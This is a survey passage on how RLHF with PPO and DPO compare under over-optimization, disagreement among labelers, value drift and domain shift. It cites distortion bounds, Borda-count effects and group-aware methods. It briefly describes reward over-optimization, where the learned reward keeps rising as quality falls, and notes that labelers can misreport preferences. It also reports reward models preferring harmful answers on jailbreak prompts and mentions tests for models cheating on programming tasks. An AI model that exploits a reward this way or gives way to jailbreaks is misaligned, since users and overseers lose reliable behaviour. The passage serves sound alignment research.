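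A continuing fall in the log-probabilities of the preferred answers is one warning sign. Developers can track it from the recorded pairs alone with almost no extra computation, but they need earlier runs to know at what level it becomes harmful. A more direct test is to sample answers at regular intervals and have a judge compare them. These checks need to start early, because DPO peaked at around half a pass through the data in the experiments by Huang and colleagues and at a quarter of a pass in the loosely constrained Pythia runs.

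PPO makes such checks easier because it already generates new answers during training. Besides the KL divergence, a developer can watch the answers' length and repeated phrases, and can send a sample to human judges. The learned reward is the most visible number but also the most misleading, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. If the developer has an ensemble of reward models, growing disagreement among them could be a better signal.

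*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that the policy's internal representations differ between over-optimized and normal answers. It feeds these representations to the reward model so that the scores adapt as the policy changes. The published illustration compares only eight answers of each kind, so using the representations to detect over-optimization is promising but not yet established.

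The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final RLHF model with human judgments not used in training, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. DPO models need the same tests. An automatic judge can replace some of the human work, but if it favors long answers, as the training data does, its scores will keep rising after people would have seen a decline in quality.

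## Whether either method holds up across different people and situations

RLHF and DPO both fit a single reward to choices pooled from many people. When those people want different things, no single reward is right for all of them, so the model's answers can serve many people badly even if the developer trains it stably and stops at peak quality.

### A weak majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the majority values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B.

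If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the fitted reward is higher for A than for B by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives A 98% of the time. The average value is then 0.37, about half of what always giving B would achieve. DPO has the same optimal policy because it fits the same choices. At β = 1, the policy would give A 60% of the time, matching the split in the population.

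Inconsistent choices can correct the ranking, because a person who wavers between two answers shows that the difference matters little to them. Perfectly consistent choices don't reveal this. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model and picks A with probability $\sigma(\kappa\times\text{difference in value})$, where κ measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At κ = 5, members of the majority pick A only 62% of the time, while members of the minority pick B 99% of the time. A wins just 38% of all comparisons, so the fitted reward correctly ranks B first. At κ = 20, A wins 53%, and the fitted reward wrongly ranks A first again.

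### What a pooled reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity. The paper describes a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. Students who need the grants lose far more from this than the majority gains in convenience.

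If the data compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted reward provably ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. An answer's rank can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70% and gets a higher reward than A. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B. If the data compared only A and B, A would get the higher reward.

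More data or a more flexible network would not fix this, because people's choices here do not follow any single reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The fitted reward does recover that ranking under some conditions, such as when people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer.

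Borda count also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-answer example, members of the majority could help A by claiming to prefer C to B. These false labels would affect both RLHF and DPO.

### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as *distortion*. This is the best average value that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the trained policy, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that training may deliver only half of what was possible. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model with the same κ. The key quantity is

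$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.53 at κ = 5 and 5.00 at κ = 10.

If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\kappa)$, however many people take part. The proof uses a population in which a small minority loves one answer and everyone else mildly prefers the others, balanced so that every comparison splits evenly. No method can then tell from the data which answer has the highest average value.

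*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. It drops the reward and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. For RLHF without a KL constraint, the distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, or 6.4 at κ = 5. For large κ, it is at least about twice that of Nash learning. The same bounds apply to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

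With a KL limit, the worst case for RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with κ, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. An example adapted from the proof shows why. At κ = 5, 97% of people have one set of values and 3% have another.

| Answer | Value to the 97% | Value to the 3% | Average value | Wins against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
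| R | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve R, the fitted reward is slightly higher for Q than for P, even though 71% of people would pick P in a direct comparison. Suppose the reference model produces R so rarely that the KL limit rules it out, leaving only P and Q. RLHF and DPO then select Q, and the average value is about a sixth of P's. Nash learning would select P here, but it would not have helped in the first example with κ = 20, because A wins most comparisons there.

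This failure occurs only when the labeled pairs differ greatly from the reference model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can grow exponentially when the pairs come from the reference model.

Generating new answers in PPO or online DPO doesn't correct the ranking of P and Q if the same reward model scores those answers. If people label the new answers instead, they will soon compare P and Q directly under either method, and most of those comparisons will favor P. The source of the labels matters more here than the choice between PPO and DPO.

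Most comparisons of PPO and DPO rely on win rates, which count how many judgments favor a model but not how much the difference matters to each person. A method can therefore win a benchmark while giving people less value on average.

### Where a model's values come from

These theories describe the optimum, not what happens in an ordinary training run. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions models expressed during training. They put 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

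Supervised fine-tuning had a large and early effect. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers by 38 points. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, instead barely changed that share and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

Bhatia and colleagues found that further training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dialogue data changed these opinions little. In most pairs in these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar views and differed mainly in style. There were exceptions, such as one set of runs on UltraFeedback in which support for climate action rose 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, but only 1 with DPO.

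To give the algorithms a clearer signal, the team generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer either the supportive or the opposed ones. Averaging the results for the Llama model over the 11 topics gives these shifts towards the preferred stance, in percentage points:

| Supervised data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
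| WildChat | Opposition | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Alpaca | Opposition | 36 | 27 | 2 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned in supervised fine-tuning, probably because of its KL penalty, and that DPO amplifies the preferred stance. The WildChat results fit this description, but the Alpaca results don't. When the Alpaca model was trained towards opposition, PPO moved it further than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. The paper also lists identical shifts for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, which is probably an error, so the last two rows may belong to Qwen.

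DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as PPO's, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. SimPO used the same low rate as PPO and also changed little in most conditions, even though it has no reference model to limit change. The low learning rate may therefore explain much of PPO's apparent stability. Whether this stability is desirable depends on the policy's starting values, because a policy that resists change also keeps bad values that the preference data are meant to correct.

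An informal 2026 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests that supervised training also matters most in much larger models. The team compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model scored very similarly on ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families.

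Preference training can also leave existing biases in place. Barnhart et al. (2024), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, ORPO and the reinforcement learning method RLOO, then tested it for open and hidden bias against African Americans. In most cases, the bias stayed about the same or got worse, and neither direct training nor reinforcement learning solved the problem.

### Unfamiliar prompts and variety

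A model also has to handle prompts unlike those in its training data. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this for RLHF with PPO, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also tested instruction-following models on new kinds of instructions, including ones with several steps that built on each other.

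RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. On news articles, both methods lost about the same amount of quality, so RLHF kept its lead but did not generalize better. On multi-step instructions, RLHF lost much less quality than supervised fine-tuning. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries, so it remained useful on unfamiliar material.

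Kirk and colleagues did not test DPO. In the original DPO experiments, DPO beat PPO on news articles, which counts against the view that RLHF always transfers better. However, *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between the policy and the data. Its theorem covers answers that vary along a single dimension, so it is weak evidence about language models.

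Newer tests often leave out PPO. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared DPO with supervised training on reasoning tasks for models that handle images and text. DPO learned the familiar answer format more slowly but did better when the test required a different one, and combining the two losses generalized best. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) compared how well supervised training, DPO and KTO, another direct method, reduce toxic answers in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. Neither study shows how RLHF would have performed.

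*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) points out that earlier work usually tested only one preference method. It compares PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO by training models in one domain and testing them in another, for summarization, helpfulness and safety.

When people disagree about the best answer, variety in a model's outputs matters, because a model that always gives the majority's answer never serves the minority. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but only slightly.

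When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, both quality and variety fell, although in theory a stronger penalty should preserve variety, as β = 1 did in the first example. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* warns that DPO may also lose variety when the preference data differ from the base model's answers, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw variety fall in both online DPO and GRPO.

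### Methods designed for disagreement

If the problem is fitting one reward to everyone, representing disagreement should help more than changing the optimizer. In the first example, if each user's group were known, a system could give A to the majority and B to the minority. The average value would be 0.76, higher than from giving everyone the same answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, does not require information about who the labelers are. Its reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests hidden context. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without including which criterion each labeler had used. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*,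 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, scored by its pessimistic end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

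The gain came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalizes answers that are very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The team tested only reward models and did not train a policy on the scores. The method suits RLHF, where a developer only has to replace the reward model, while DPO would need a different loss.

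*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses information about the user instead. Its method, GLHF, keeps a separate distribution over answers for each group and blends those of all the groups a user belongs to. One comparison from that user updates all of these groups' distributions. With enough data, GLHF guarantees a distortion of at most $D(\kappa)$ for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

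The team tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, and on AI-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Each simulated learner saw one comparison per person. The table gives the distortion for the worst-off group, measured against the best single distribution for that group.

| Method | Coffees | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
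| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal or random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Using group information made a much larger difference than switching between the two algorithms that lacked it. On coffee, those two algorithms raised average value at the expense of several groups, so the worst-off group fared worse than it did even under random choice.

This is the most direct support for the view that the optimizer matters less than information about people, but the experiments are small. They involved choosing among four coffees or six fixed answers, and did not train a language model or include PPO or DPO. Brodkey and colleagues also selected the coffee groups partly by judgment after seeing some of the data. In practice, a developer would need to know which group each user belongs to during training and afterwards.

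Other methods modify DPO to handle changes in who uses the model or what they ask. *TPO* (2026) distinguishes between changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts each group writes, and in the preferences themselves. It argues that earlier robust versions of DPO did not handle all three together. Preferences also change over time, and a fixed dataset cannot capture this, whether it is used for RLHF or DPO.

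Raising average value can also be the wrong goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences end up deciding what the model does. Personalization has a limit because some choices affect people other than the user. If a user wants help harming someone, matching the answer to that user's preferences makes the model worse.
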